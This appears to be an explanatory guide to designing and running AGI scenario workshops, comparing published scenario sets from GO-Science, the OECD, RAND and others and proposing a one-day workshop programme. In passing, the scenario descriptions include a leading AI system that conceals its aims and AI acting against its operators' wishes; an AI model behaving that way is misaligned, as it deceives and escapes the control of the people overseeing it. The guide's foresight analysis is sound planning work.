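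The Millennium Project, an international think tank that studies the future, recruited in phases. It describes the first as collecting the views of 55 AGI leaders from the US, China, the UK, the EU, Canada and Russia on 22 questions. It interviewed only about 25 of them and took the views of the other 30 from existing material (Millennium Project, 2023). For example, it took the views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from YouTube and his company's blog. Organisers can't ask follow-up questions when they rely on existing material. The experts who took part could also choose which questions to answer, according to FFRC (2023), a Finnish futures research centre, so a question may have fewer than 55 answers.

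The second phase ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Its organisers wanted politicians, international lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AGI experts, since global rules would need all of them. They recruited through the Millennium Project's offices and contacts around the world and published an open invitation to people who study or work on AGI governance. The Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* says that 335 people from 65 countries assessed the proposals. The original report, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), says that 338 people signed in and 229 of them gave at least one answer. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. The panel was international, but its members already cared enough about AGI governance to answer a long questionnaire.

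CIGI and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recruited people closer to power. CIGI's co-host was a government office, which helps explain how a think tank could spend a day with intelligence officials. The FAS forum brought about 80 participants from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society to the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The two members of Congress FAS names, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, are both Democrats. RAND's much smaller 2024 backcasting workshop included a former member of Congress from each party, which is worth copying when the results will need support from both.

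The British scenarios show that the grid can expose a gap even in a well-connected exercise. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts for its first report and the paper that preceded it. Of the 29 external experts it names, six worked for Google DeepMind and none represented a trade union. Around twenty government bodies contributed in 2023 and thirteen in 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits, is on neither list, although both sets of scenarios include job losses. The department may have helped in other ways, but anyone who wants to test benefit policy should invite its staff.

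### A small group or a broad one

The best argument for a small expert group is that difficult reasoning takes time. The OECD says its group meets for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. If all 65 members shared that time equally, each would have about 83 seconds to speak. Several members said the group had become too large for everyone to contribute properly, and in March 2025 it planned sub-groups on AI capabilities and on agents, meaning AI systems that act with some independence. A small group is also more likely to build the trust people need to admit they have changed their minds.

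A broad group can notice an assumption that every member of a small one shares. The Millennium Project also argues, on grounds of consent, that rules for AGI will fail if a small circle of experts and powerful states designs them alone. This argument matters most when an exercise is meant to recommend rules for everybody, and less when a crisis team is rehearsing its own procedures.

Consulting a wide range of people can make the discussion shallower, as the Millennium Project's second phase showed. Respondents rated five models for governing AGI, from a United Nations agency to a decentralised system that nobody owns. The share who considered each model effective ranged only from 41% to 51%, so the ratings were little help in choosing between very different plans. One respondent put the chance of a "singularity event" within six years at 90%, and another trusted private competition more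 than public regulation. Respondents could read each other's comments and revise their own, but it is hard to work out why two people disagree through a questionnaire.

Separate rounds can combine some of the advantages of a small team, which can write in detail, and a wider group, which can correct the draft. For example, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios to health and care. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the results were credible and complete, and revised the scenarios after analysing the transcripts.

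The order of the rounds affects who has influence. In GO-Science's first project, the public reacted to five scenarios that experts had already chosen. In a project on AI skills, researchers for the UK government instead developed draft scenarios in a dialogue with the public and then asked stakeholders to test them. The stakeholders came from seven industries and met online for three hours, according to the UK government's *AI skills for life and work stakeholder engagement report*.

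For the office-work question, an organiser could first ask workers and job-seekers what they fear losing, give their answers to the 16-person workshop, and then send the workshop's draft to a larger group for criticism. This takes longer than a single workshop, and it works only if the organiser leaves time to change the draft.

### Secrecy, funding and absent participants

Even well-chosen participants may be unable to say what they know. AI company employees usually can't discuss unreleased models, and officials can't reveal classified information or contradict their minister. Officials may also worry that a newspaper will report their speculation about mass unemployment as government policy.

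The OECD, CIGI and FAS all met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it or who else was there. This makes speculation safer. The rule doesn't protect trade secrets or classified facts, because other guests can still repeat them. Organisers can partly avoid this problem by asking conditional questions. For example, they could ask an engineer, "If a model could do a month of office work, what would your company check before selling it?" She can then give her judgement without saying whether such a model exists. Former employees and independent testers can sometimes say more.

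Anonymity makes it harder for readers to judge participants' remarks. One participant in the Ottawa workshop argued that the spread of AI would transform national security even if the technology stopped improving. Readers of the CIGI report can't tell whether this came from an intelligence officer or from someone who sells AI to governments, which would affect how they interpret it. Participants could agree in advance that the report may identify speakers by group, such as "an official" or "an industry participant", provided that each group has several people in it. Officials who still won't speak openly might answer a confidential questionnaire. The Institute for Security and Technology used one for its survey and published only combined figures and a few unattributed quotations.

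Readers also need to know who paid. The Future of Life Institute funded several of these exercises:

- It shared the cost of the Millennium Project's first phase with the Dubai Future Foundation, according to the Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026). Two people from the institute, Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, were among the 55 AGI leaders.
- It paid for the FAS events, which had more than 300 attendees in total. One of its staff wrote a paper that participants received before a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology.
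- It supported the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, as Tkeshelashvili (2026), one of the survey's authors, acknowledges.

In March 2023 the institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its funding does not make the findings wrong. The survey was designed partly to study loss of control, yet its respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat. But a reader who finds the same concern in all three projects should not count them as three fully independent sources, because a funder can influence which questions people study. AI companies have at least as strong an interest in the answers. An organiser can ask every guest to declare employers, shareholdings and grants at the start, and can ask someone who disagrees with the funder to write part of the background reading.

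Chinese experts may be the hardest people to invite. Participants in the FAS forum discussed China and warned against treating AGI as a symmetrical race. In their account, American companies often pursue breakthroughs, while China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. The institutions FAS names for its outside experts are American. CIGI's report calls for cooperation between the US and China, but its workshop included Canadian intelligence officials, so it could hardly have included a Chinese official. A China specialist can explain Beijing's published strategy but is much less able to predict how a Chinese official would react to, say, an American offer of mutual data centre inspections.

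The Millennium Project included some Chinese views. Six of its 55 AGI leaders had Chinese affiliations, among them Alibaba's research institute and Tongji University, and three of the six were anonymous. A later panel on AGI for the United Nations General Assembly's Council of Presidents included Lan Xue of China. All its members served in a personal capacity. An organiser who has to exclude Chinese guests from a workshop could interview some separately and let them comment on a public version of the scenarios. They might repeat the official line, especially if they expect their government to read the results, but they could still point out where foreigners had misunderstood it.

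## Building a set of AGI scenarios

Once a group has a question and people to answer it, it can borrow a published set of scenarios or build its own. Either way, the main choice is which uncertainties will vary between scenarios, because the group can't test how an option fares under different outcomes of an uncertainty if the outcome is the same in every scenario.

### Two uncertainties, four scenarios

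Many workshops build their scenarios from two critical uncertainties. Participants list the factors that affect the focal question, pick two that are important and hard to predict, and describe two opposite outcomes for each. These outcomes form a two-by-two grid, and the group writes one scenario for each corner. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the advance of AI and the readiness of workers to use it as its two uncertainties. In Supercharged Progress, the scenario where both are high, productivity soars and people can take advantage of the change.

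The education ministry that must choose between funding office training for ten years and for two years at a time could use the same method. Its axes might be how much office work AI can do by 2030 and how quickly employers adopt it. A ten-year programme would probably fail in the scenario where AI is capable and employers adopt it quickly.

However, GO-Science has two scenarios in that corner, with different outcomes for workers. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most tasks a remote worker could do, and adoption scores 4 or 5 out of 5. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable and office workers direct teams of AI agents. A long training programme might do well there. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. The ministry's grid can't separate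 the two because it leaves out whether AI helps workers or replaces them.

Changing one of the axes would not solve the problem. The six uncertainties that GO-Science now uses allow 15 different two-axis grids, and each grid leaves out four of the six. These omissions are serious for AGI because a change in who controls the systems, whether the systems do what their operators intend, or whether governments cooperate could turn a good future into a bad one without a change on either axis.

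The glossary to the 2023 scenarios from GO-Science advises choosing independent axes, but AI capability and adoption are related, since more capable AI usually attracts more users. The more closely two axes are related, the less plausible two of the four combinations become, and the group may end up with only two scenarios it takes seriously.

The two-axis method still suits a group that has one afternoon and a question where two factors clearly matter most. People can remember its four stories and draw the grid from memory for a colleague.

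### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Morphological analysis can handle more uncertainties. The group lists all combinations of outcomes across several uncertainties and removes those that contradict themselves. GO-Science combined this method with expert workshops in 2023, and more than 70 experts contributed. The project began with 27 narrow uncertainties, such as whether AI can improve itself and how far the world relies on global supply chains. It grouped them into five broad ones and described two extreme outcomes for each:

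- **Capability:** AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight, or early AGI sets its own goals and improves itself.
- **Access:** large technology companies control the leading systems, or start-ups and open-source developers have them too.
- **Safety:** safeguards keep pace with AI, or they fall behind.
- **Use:** AI becomes part of many daily activities, or people and businesses make less use of it.
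- **Global cooperation:** countries share resources and align their rules, or they withhold resources and conflict increases.

Five axes with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science calls limiting each axis to two outcomes an unrealistic simplification, but it needed this to reach a manageable number of scenarios and added the detail back afterwards.

The next step was to test each outcome against every outcome on the other axes. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four pairs of outcomes, so a complete check takes 10 × 4 = 40 judgements, or 80 minutes at two minutes each. Rejecting one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes have 2³ = 8 combinations of outcomes.

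Open access and low global cooperation, for example, seem to contradict each other. The description of open access includes an unconstrained supply of chips, while that of low cooperation includes conflict and disrupted supply chains. A strict group would reject the pair, leaving 24 combinations.

GO-Science evidently did not reject this pair, because two of its five final scenarios combine the highest score for open access with a score of 1 or 2 for cooperation. The pair is defensible because open access also includes a lower need for computing power, and models that run on few chips could spread during a chip shortage. The contradiction came from packing several claims into one outcome. Before rejecting a pair, a group should therefore check whether dropping one detail would leave a believable story. If so, it should keep the pair without that detail.

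Judgements about what is believable can also change. None of the 2023 scenarios combined unsafe AI with heavy use, because "higher use" in that set came with positive public feeling about AI, which is hard to reconcile with systems that produce harmful content. The 2026 set includes this combination in Take-Off, where security has the lowest score and adoption scores 4 out of 5, because countries are in an arms race and the leading AI system conceals its aims. If a group writes down why it rejected each pair, a later group can more easily reopen the decision.

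The checks left 13 combinations, and GO-Science asked experts to vote on them to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the usual criteria for scenarios: each should be plausible, consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what people expect, and they should differ from one another in structure. Voting is quick, but a vote on individual scenarios is a poor test of the last criterion, because people may choose the most vivid ones and end up with several that resemble one another.

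A better test is to put the scores in a table and read down each column. In the 2023 set, global cooperation never scored above 3, so nobody could use the set to test a policy in a cooperative world. This was partly deliberate, because the office had left out benign futures, but an organiser should notice such a gap before the set is final.

### The 2026 revision

GO-Science revised its scenarios in June 2026 because AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had all changed so much. It kept the method and most of the uncertainties. Besides separating labour displacement from adoption, it moved shortages of computing power and data from access to capability, which they affect more directly. It also renamed safety "security" and rewrote the evidence for every uncertainty. The new scenarios have these scores on scales from 1 to 5:

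| Scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

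A one-point difference means little. For instance, an annex to the report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself gives a 3.

GO-Science replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because it no longer thought that AI was likely to disappoint altogether. It expected companies to find new ways to build existing models into products even if progress slowed. GO-Science also raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, because many firms would have to adopt AI before it could displace workers on a large scale. This was in effect a consistency check on the older scenario, which had combined widespread job losses with only moderate use.

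Take-Off merged two of the older scenarios that both involved AI acting against its operators' wishes. Its safety score was lowered from 4 to 1 to make that danger explicit. The merger left room for Augmented Growth, in which AI is highly capable but has not replaced most workers.

The scales also changed between the two sets, so their scores are not directly comparable. The capability score of the "Wild West" scenario fell from 3 to 1 when it became Open Frontier, because GO-Science wanted it to show a slowdown. But AI in Open Frontier writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, whereas the lowest point on the 2023 scale was a system that could do little more than respond to requests.

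The scores in each column of the new table range from 1 to 5, so every uncertainty appears at both extremes. In the 2023 set, use and cooperation did not. But the revision also removed the combination of high capability and low use. One of the merged scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, had the highest capability score but only a 2 for use. In the new set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4.

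GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI might not be widely adopted if developers restrict access or if laws and habits stand in the way. This possibility is important for AGI because a company could have such a system for months before anyone outside used it. A security ministry that borrows the GO-Science set should add a scenario of this kind.

Five-point scales describe a future better than two-ended axes, but they make it much harder to check every pair of scores. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. They form 15 pairs with 25 combinations of scores each, so the group would need 15 × 25 = 375 judgements, which would take twelve and a half hours at two minutes each. Each rejection would remove only 4% of the combinations, compared with 25% in the 2023 design. Three-point scales would need 135 judgements. The most practical course is to eliminate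 combinations using two-ended axes, then add the finer scores to the remaining scenarios, which is roughly how the British sets developed.

The report also lists outcomes that tend to occur together. For example, higher security tends to mean more labour displacement, because firms give secure AI more freedom to act. Augmented Growth is an exception. It scores 5 for security and 2 for displacement, because laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. A group that rejected every unlikely pair of outcomes would have excluded this scenario and kept only the futures it already expected. A group should reject a pair only when nobody can explain how the two outcomes could coexist.

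### Sets built around progress, concentration and power

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) builds the OECD's set around a single uncertainty, the pace of AI progress. In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. If it stalls or slows, people still have to give AI clearly defined tasks or detailed guidance. If it continues, AI does many professional tasks that take a person a month, but still has trouble learning as it works. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategic goals.

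The scenarios in this set differ in more than speed. Hobbs and colleagues score AI on nine kinds of ability, including language, social interaction, creativity and physical manipulation. Each trajectory has two variants with different strengths and weaknesses. If progress continues, for example, one variant is a forgetful AI and the other works only in the digital world. These details help planners who would otherwise treat "human-level" as one quantity, because a digital-only AI might do an accountant's work but be no use in a care home.

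The published set still leaves out who controls AI and how widely people use it, the gap that members of the OECD's expert group noticed in an early draft. It is therefore more useful for building other scenarios than for testing a policy directly. The education ministry could take two of the four trajectories and combine each with different assumptions about adoption and jobs.

The lowest trajectory is already out of date. It assumes that AI stays at roughly the level of October 2025, the evidence cutoff, and can do tasks that take people hours. By February 2026, METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete had reached 12 hours. A "no further progress" scenario is useful for checking whether a plan depends on better AI, but its starting point needs regular updates.

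*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, maps five scenarios on two axes: whether progress is gradual or fast, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI. The think tank built the scenarios from a larger set of factors. It started with 25 and kept nine that were relevant to decisions and as independent of one another as possible. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

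The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could exclude. In one triplet, a single developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no multilateral agreement on AI safety. If the developer with the long lead is American, the first two answers contradict each other, because it must also be at least a year ahead of China. With an agreement, that developer could instead be an international consortium, while the best American and Chinese developers stayed close together, so a check of pairs alone would have missed this triplet. Under the strict wording of the definitions, a Chinese company with a year's lead would also avoid the contradiction, so such definitions should be written carefully.

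Some combinations were excluded for reasons other than contradiction. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not lead to large-scale misuse. It did this to concentrate on misuse and limit the number of scenarios, not because it thought such futures unlikely. That may be sensible for a general set, but a government deciding whether to allow the release of such models should restore these futures, because otherwise it would test the policy mainly against futures in which the policy goes wrong.

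The team also ruled out scenarios with an American-Chinese AI arms race but no automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as so urgent in that case. This exclusion is more questionable, since governments may race because they expect a breakthrough, well before anyone has achieved it.

The remaining combinations fell into about ten groups, which became five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, a fictional company makes one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, investors leave, and people gradually get used to cheap and useful AI. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and outsiders strip out its safeguards, which starts a wave of automated hacking. The two endings show how much may depend on one event. Expert reviewers suggested another of the endings, in which an arms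 race leads to a long standoff. The team had assumed that the race would end in acute conflict.

The Centre for Future Generations admits that its two axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. This does little harm because the team built the scenarios from nine factors and used the axes only to help readers navigate them. Two axes are better suited to this than to generating scenarios.

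The choice of factors depends on the reader. The Centre for Future Generations dropped job losses as a factor because it saw them largely as a result of how autonomous AI systems become. GO-Science gave job losses their own scale, and its two middle scenarios have equally capable AI but very different labour markets. GO-Science's choice is clearly better for the education ministry, though losing that detail matters less to someone designing an international safety agreement.

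RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight scenarios about power between states. It assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world. The scenarios combine two ways of developing AGI, by one leading actor or by several in a close race, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, AGI strengthens its adversaries, AGI weakens both, or development stops before AGI exists. In The New '90s, the United States leads alone and gains power. In Cold War 2, several actors develop AGI and the United States loses its clear advantage over China. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a war halts the leading project.

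Pavel and colleagues admit that their axes are not fully independent. For example, cheap training would let more actors develop AGI and would also make American dominance less likely. A more serious limitation is that one axis describes outcomes. An official who wants to know whether export controls would help the United States learns little from a scenario that already assumes an American victory.

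A list of assumptions follows each scenario and makes it more useful. The scenario in which a coalition of democracies leads depends on American investment and talent, cooperation between allies over chips, and developers being able to control AGI. It also depends on technical leadership bringing an advantage, which the authors consider uncertain because a close follower might gain just as much. An official can ask which of these assumptions a policy would support, and what would happen if one failed. A Brazilian official would need a different outcome axis, because the current one covers only outcomes for America and its rivals.

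### Whether to attach probabilities

GO-Science does not attach probabilities to its scenarios. Neither do Hobbs and colleagues, who thought the uncertainty was too great. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict progress. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities but decided that readers would think harder about each future without them. Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact, including some that may be unlikely.

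A low probability can end the discussion of a future before anyone has thought it through, and it may reflect little more than how strange that future sounds. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable.

Probabilities are also a poor fit for detailed stories. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Every detail that makes the story easier to imagine lowers its probability. The British scenarios also overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five. Their probabilities would therefore not have to add up to 100%, and in 2030 nobody could say for certain which of them had happened.

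Leaving out probabilities does not stop readers from supplying their own. Someone who sees four scenarios of equal length may treat each as having a 25% chance. Hobbs and colleagues make a much weaker claim, that the evidence can't rule any of them out. A finance minister who can fund only one large programme also needs to know whether her advisers think Take-Off is a remote danger or the most likely outcome, and she will have to guess if they have a view but don't share it.

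The best compromise is to attach probabilities to broad, mutually exclusive outcomes but not to the stories. Once the boundaries between the three capability levels in the British set are fixed, forecasters could estimate how likely AI is to be at each level by the end of 2030. If a forecaster gives 25%, 50% and 25%, the 50% covers every future with AI at the middle level, of which Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are only two.

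The organiser should ask participants to estimate each scenario's probability after the group has written and discussed the scenarios, and should report the range of estimates along with any average. A cheap preparation against a large loss may be justified without these estimates.

### Networks of scenarios and causal maps

Another weakness of morphological analysis, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, is that it describes the world at the end of the period but not the chain of events leading there. Somebody has to invent that chain afterwards. This matters for AGI because two paths to the same system may give a government very different amounts of warning.

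In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) proposed methods that begin with the routes to human-level artificial intelligence (HLAI). They wanted to improve on the 2009 AGI roadmap workshop, which had produced a collection of milestones but no agreed path between them.

Their preferred method is scenario network mapping. Around 20 people spend several days creating 30 to 50 scenarios and drawing arrows from causes to effects. Each scenario can contain smaller ones and belong to a larger one, and it may be as small as a single development. For example, one scenario might be "AI agents complete month-long projects", with arrows to "firms stop hiring junior staff" and "AI companies automate most of their research". An arrow could also lead to automated research from "a new learning method makes training much cheaper". Researchers who disagree about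 the most likely route can put both on the map. If many routes pass through the same development, planners know to watch it.

The network's size is also its main difficulty. Forty scenarios have 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible arrows between them, far more than a group can discuss in a few days. Participants will draw the arrows that occur to them, so a missing arrow may mean only that nobody thought of it.

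Gruetzemacher and Paradice call the failure of the 2009 workshop the best evidence for using the new techniques. This is weak evidence, because the failure of one method in a single small workshop doesn't show that another would have succeeded. They also note that people normally use scenario mapping to study markets and other forces around a technology, and seldom to map its technical components. A related method for planning sustainable companies gave them better evidence, but planning a company is very different from planning for AGI.

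In a fuzzy cognitive map, each factor has a value, and each arrow has a numerical weight for how strongly one factor raises or lowers another. A computer, or a person working by hand, can then calculate how a change in one factor spreads through the map.

A small map might have three factors: investment in AI, AI capability and regulation. They start at 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Investment raises capability with a weight of +0.6, capability raises regulation with a weight of +0.7, and regulation lowers investment with a weight of −0.5. Each factor's new value is its old value plus the weighted value of the factor that affects it. All three change at the same time, based on the values from the previous step.

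In the first step:

- Investment stays at 0.5, because regulation is still zero: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- Capability rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- Regulation rises to 0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

In the second step:

- Investment falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.43.
- Capability rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8.
- Regulation rises to 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.49.

Capability has quadrupled before regulation has had much effect on investment. This delay comes from how the map is linked, since capability must rise before regulation does, and regulation must rise before investment falls. A group could discover this without being confident in the exact weights. It could also test how a disagreement affects the results. If one expert thinks that regulation hardly deters investors and changes the weight from −0.5 to −0.1, investment after three steps is about 0.44 instead of 0.19.

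The values have no natural units, so an investment of 0.5 doesn't represent a sum of money, and the steps don't represent years. Capability would pass 1 in a third step, so if 1 is meant to be the maximum, the map needs an extra rule to keep values within the scale, as practical maps usually have. The method is good for checking whether a story about causes is coherent and for finding the arrows on which the result depends, but not for estimating when AGI will arrive.

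Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed these methods for AGI without trying them out. GO-Science, the Centre for Future Generations, Pavel and colleagues, and Hobbs and colleagues used other methods for their later scenario sets. Hobbs and colleagues combined several, including technology roadmapping, which had disappointed the organisers in 2009.

Abdelwahed and colleagues made a more recent attempt to generate whole chains of events, using a computer program called Polyscene. They gave it the state of relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and a set of rules about what countries can do to one another. The six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. Allowing at most five events, the program found eight narratives, which between them put five of the 15 pairs at war. Three wars broke out among these countries by January 2026, and all three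 appeared in the narratives. In a separate test on shipping, the program included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

The researchers published this test after the wars had begun, so they may have had some idea of what the program needed to find when they wrote the rules. The method would also be harder to apply to AGI. Diplomats have centuries of examples of how countries start wars, but a rule about what a company does when its AI can improve itself would have to come from the same experts whose disagreements the scenarios are meant to explore.

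## Running the workshop and handling disagreement

In October 2009, thirteen researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a route to human-level AI. The organisers, who included Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel, had picked people whose main work was on that goal. They wanted a series of milestones along a path that everyone accepted, so that the field could measure its progress, but the workshop produced seven milestones without an agreed path.

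As Gruetzemacher and Paradice summarise Goertzel's later account, the experts agreed on very little and tended to favour roadmaps that suited their own research. The organisers concluded that AGI was like a mountain peak with many routes to the top, and that nobody could tell from the bottom which was easiest.

Self-interest may not be the whole explanation. In the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant wrote that the main problem was that nobody really knew how intelligence works, or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or a huge collection of tricks. A researcher who thinks logic is the key to intelligence will study logic and also put it on the roadmap, so favouring one's own approach does not prove bias. People outside the meeting disagreed too. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a survey of 21 people who attended an AGI conference that year. They agreed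 little on the order in which AI would reach milestones such as passing the Turing test, matching a third-grade pupil and doing Nobel-quality science.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) deliberately left the milestones in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* unordered, because any fixed order would have favoured one camp of researchers. Those in developmental robotics and deep learning often assumed that an AI should learn to see and move before it learned language and reasoning, while those who worked on logic often started with language and reasoning. The group placed the milestones on a grid, with one axis for the stages of a child's individual development and the other for the child's growing engagement with society and culture.

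Each milestone was a "scenario", which in 2009 meant a set of tasks in a particular environment rather than a story about the future. In one, an AI had to learn video games that its developers had never seen. In the Wozniak test, a robot had to enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee. The final goal, which came from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, was a system that could automate most of the tasks people do for pay.

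This failed as a roadmap, because it didn't show funders what to pay for next or governments how much warning to expect. But researchers with competing approaches could now try the same tests and compare results. They also had a provisional target and a list of 14 areas of human competence, which helped them notice when a test was too narrow.

Measuring progress towards AGI remained hard. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) observed that it is fairly easy to name a test for finished AGI, such as earning a university degree as a human student would, but difficult to devise a good one for partial progress. In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice argued that AI had completed more than half of the 2009 map, but warned against concluding that it was more than halfway to AGI. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* later found that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack robust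 comparisons with people.

The organisers had defined success as agreement, so disagreement looked like failure. A better aim for a workshop is to find out what the group agrees on, what it disputes and what evidence would settle each dispute.

### A programme for one day

*Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) proposes replacing the 2009 workshop with one that brings together 15 to 20 experts for about 16 hours over two days. A group that already has its scenarios and only needs to test a decision can do so in one day.

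Suppose the education ministry invites 16 people to decide whether to fund office training for ten years or for two years at a time. It gives them three scenarios: AI progress is slow, AI makes office workers more productive, or AI replaces many of them.

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Participants receive about ten pages of reading |
| 9:30–9:45 | The facilitator explains the question, the definition of AGI and the rules |
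| 9:45–10:15 | Participants write down their judgements privately |
| 10:15–11:00 | The facilitator displays the answers without names, and each person gives a reason for one of them |
| 11:00–11:15 | Break |
| 11:15–12:45 | Four mixed groups test both options in two scenarios |
| 12:45–13:30 | Lunch |
| 13:30–14:15 | The same groups test both options in the third scenario |
| 14:15–15:15 | Everyone compares the groups' results |
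| 15:15–15:30 | Break |
| 15:30–15:50 | Participants revise their judgements privately |
| 15:50–16:30 | The group records what it agrees on and who dissents |

The advance reading should contain the question, the definition, the scenarios and the best short argument against the organiser's view of AI. Without this reading, the technologists will spend the first hour explaining AI to everyone else, and their explanation will become the group's starting point. In 2009 participants also submitted their proposed tests in advance, which is probably one reason the meeting produced usable results.

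On the private sheet, each person chooses an option, rates how well both options would do in each scenario, and says what evidence would change their mind. Interviewers asked AI researchers that last question for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and it works just as well with officials. If the group skips this step, the first confident speaker limits which answers others feel comfortable giving, and the organiser can't tell later whether anyone changed their mind.

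Writing also forces people to be specific. In July 2025, David Duvenaud convened a workshop on society after AGI. He later wished the organisers had prompted speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

During the sharing session, participants may defend any answer on display, including one they didn't write. A junior official can therefore explain why somebody might reject her minister's plan without admitting that she does. If the organiser skips this session, people enter the small groups without knowing how much they disagree.

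Small groups give people time to think aloud, about 34 minutes each when four people share 135 minutes. Each group should have a technologist, an AGI researcher, an official and someone who knows offices or training, because four technologists together would probably talk mostly about AI models. A second facilitator helps, since one person can't follow four conversations.

The plenary session is for comparing results, so groups should report only their ratings and the assumption that mattered most. Suppose two groups think the ten-year programme would survive in the scenario where AI replaces workers, and two think it would collapse. The facilitator might discover that the first two assumed the ministry could rewrite the courses every year. Without a plenary, the report would attribute the disagreement to different views about AI, when the groups actually disagreed about what the contract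 allows.

The private revision shows whether people were persuaded or just stopped arguing. Suppose six people preferred the ten-year programme in the morning and only one defends it in the plenary. If five of the six still choose it on paper at 15:50, the group is further from consensus than the plenary suggested.

In the final step, the facilitator puts each draft conclusion on a screen with the number of people who support it. Anyone who disagrees can add up to 100 words, which the report prints unedited. They write these objections during the workshop because people often won't bother if they have to write them from memory a week later.

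Gruetzemacher and Paradice's programme has no such step. Participants vote with stickers, and the facilitator then guides the group in removing unnecessary or unpopular milestones. Sticker votes are a quick way to choose what to discuss next, but they are poorly suited to deciding what to delete. In 2009, they might have produced the tidy roadmap the organisers wanted by removing the minority's routes.

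The case for this order of steps is mostly common sense. Delphi surveys use a similar idea, in that experts answer again after seeing the group's earlier answers, but that doesn't show that this timetable produces better plans for AGI. An organiser who runs the workshop several times could test part of the timetable by letting some groups talk before they write and comparing how much answers vary in those groups and in the groups that write first.

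### When the discussion goes wrong

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term's popularity leads people to think they mean the same thing by it when they don't. A typical sign is that two people accept the same forecast but give the ministry opposite advice, and neither can see why. The facilitator can ban the word for 15 minutes and ask speakers to describe what the system does, how reliably and at what cost. Someone who dislikes the day's definition can have the objection recorded and still use the definition, much as the 2009 group adopted Nilsson's goal without agreeing on what intelligence is.

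Sessions also drift into arguments about dates. The facilitator should intervene when people have been quoting years for ten minutes without mentioning the training budget. More discussion is unlikely to settle the dates. In the survey that AI Impacts summarises, the median answers were 2020 for a 10% chance of AI passing a Turing test and 2075 for a 90% chance. The facilitator can write the group's earliest and latest dates on the wall and ask what the ministry should do differently in each case. If the answer is "nothing", the group can move on, but if a late date favours the ten-year programme, the group has learned that timing affects the decision.

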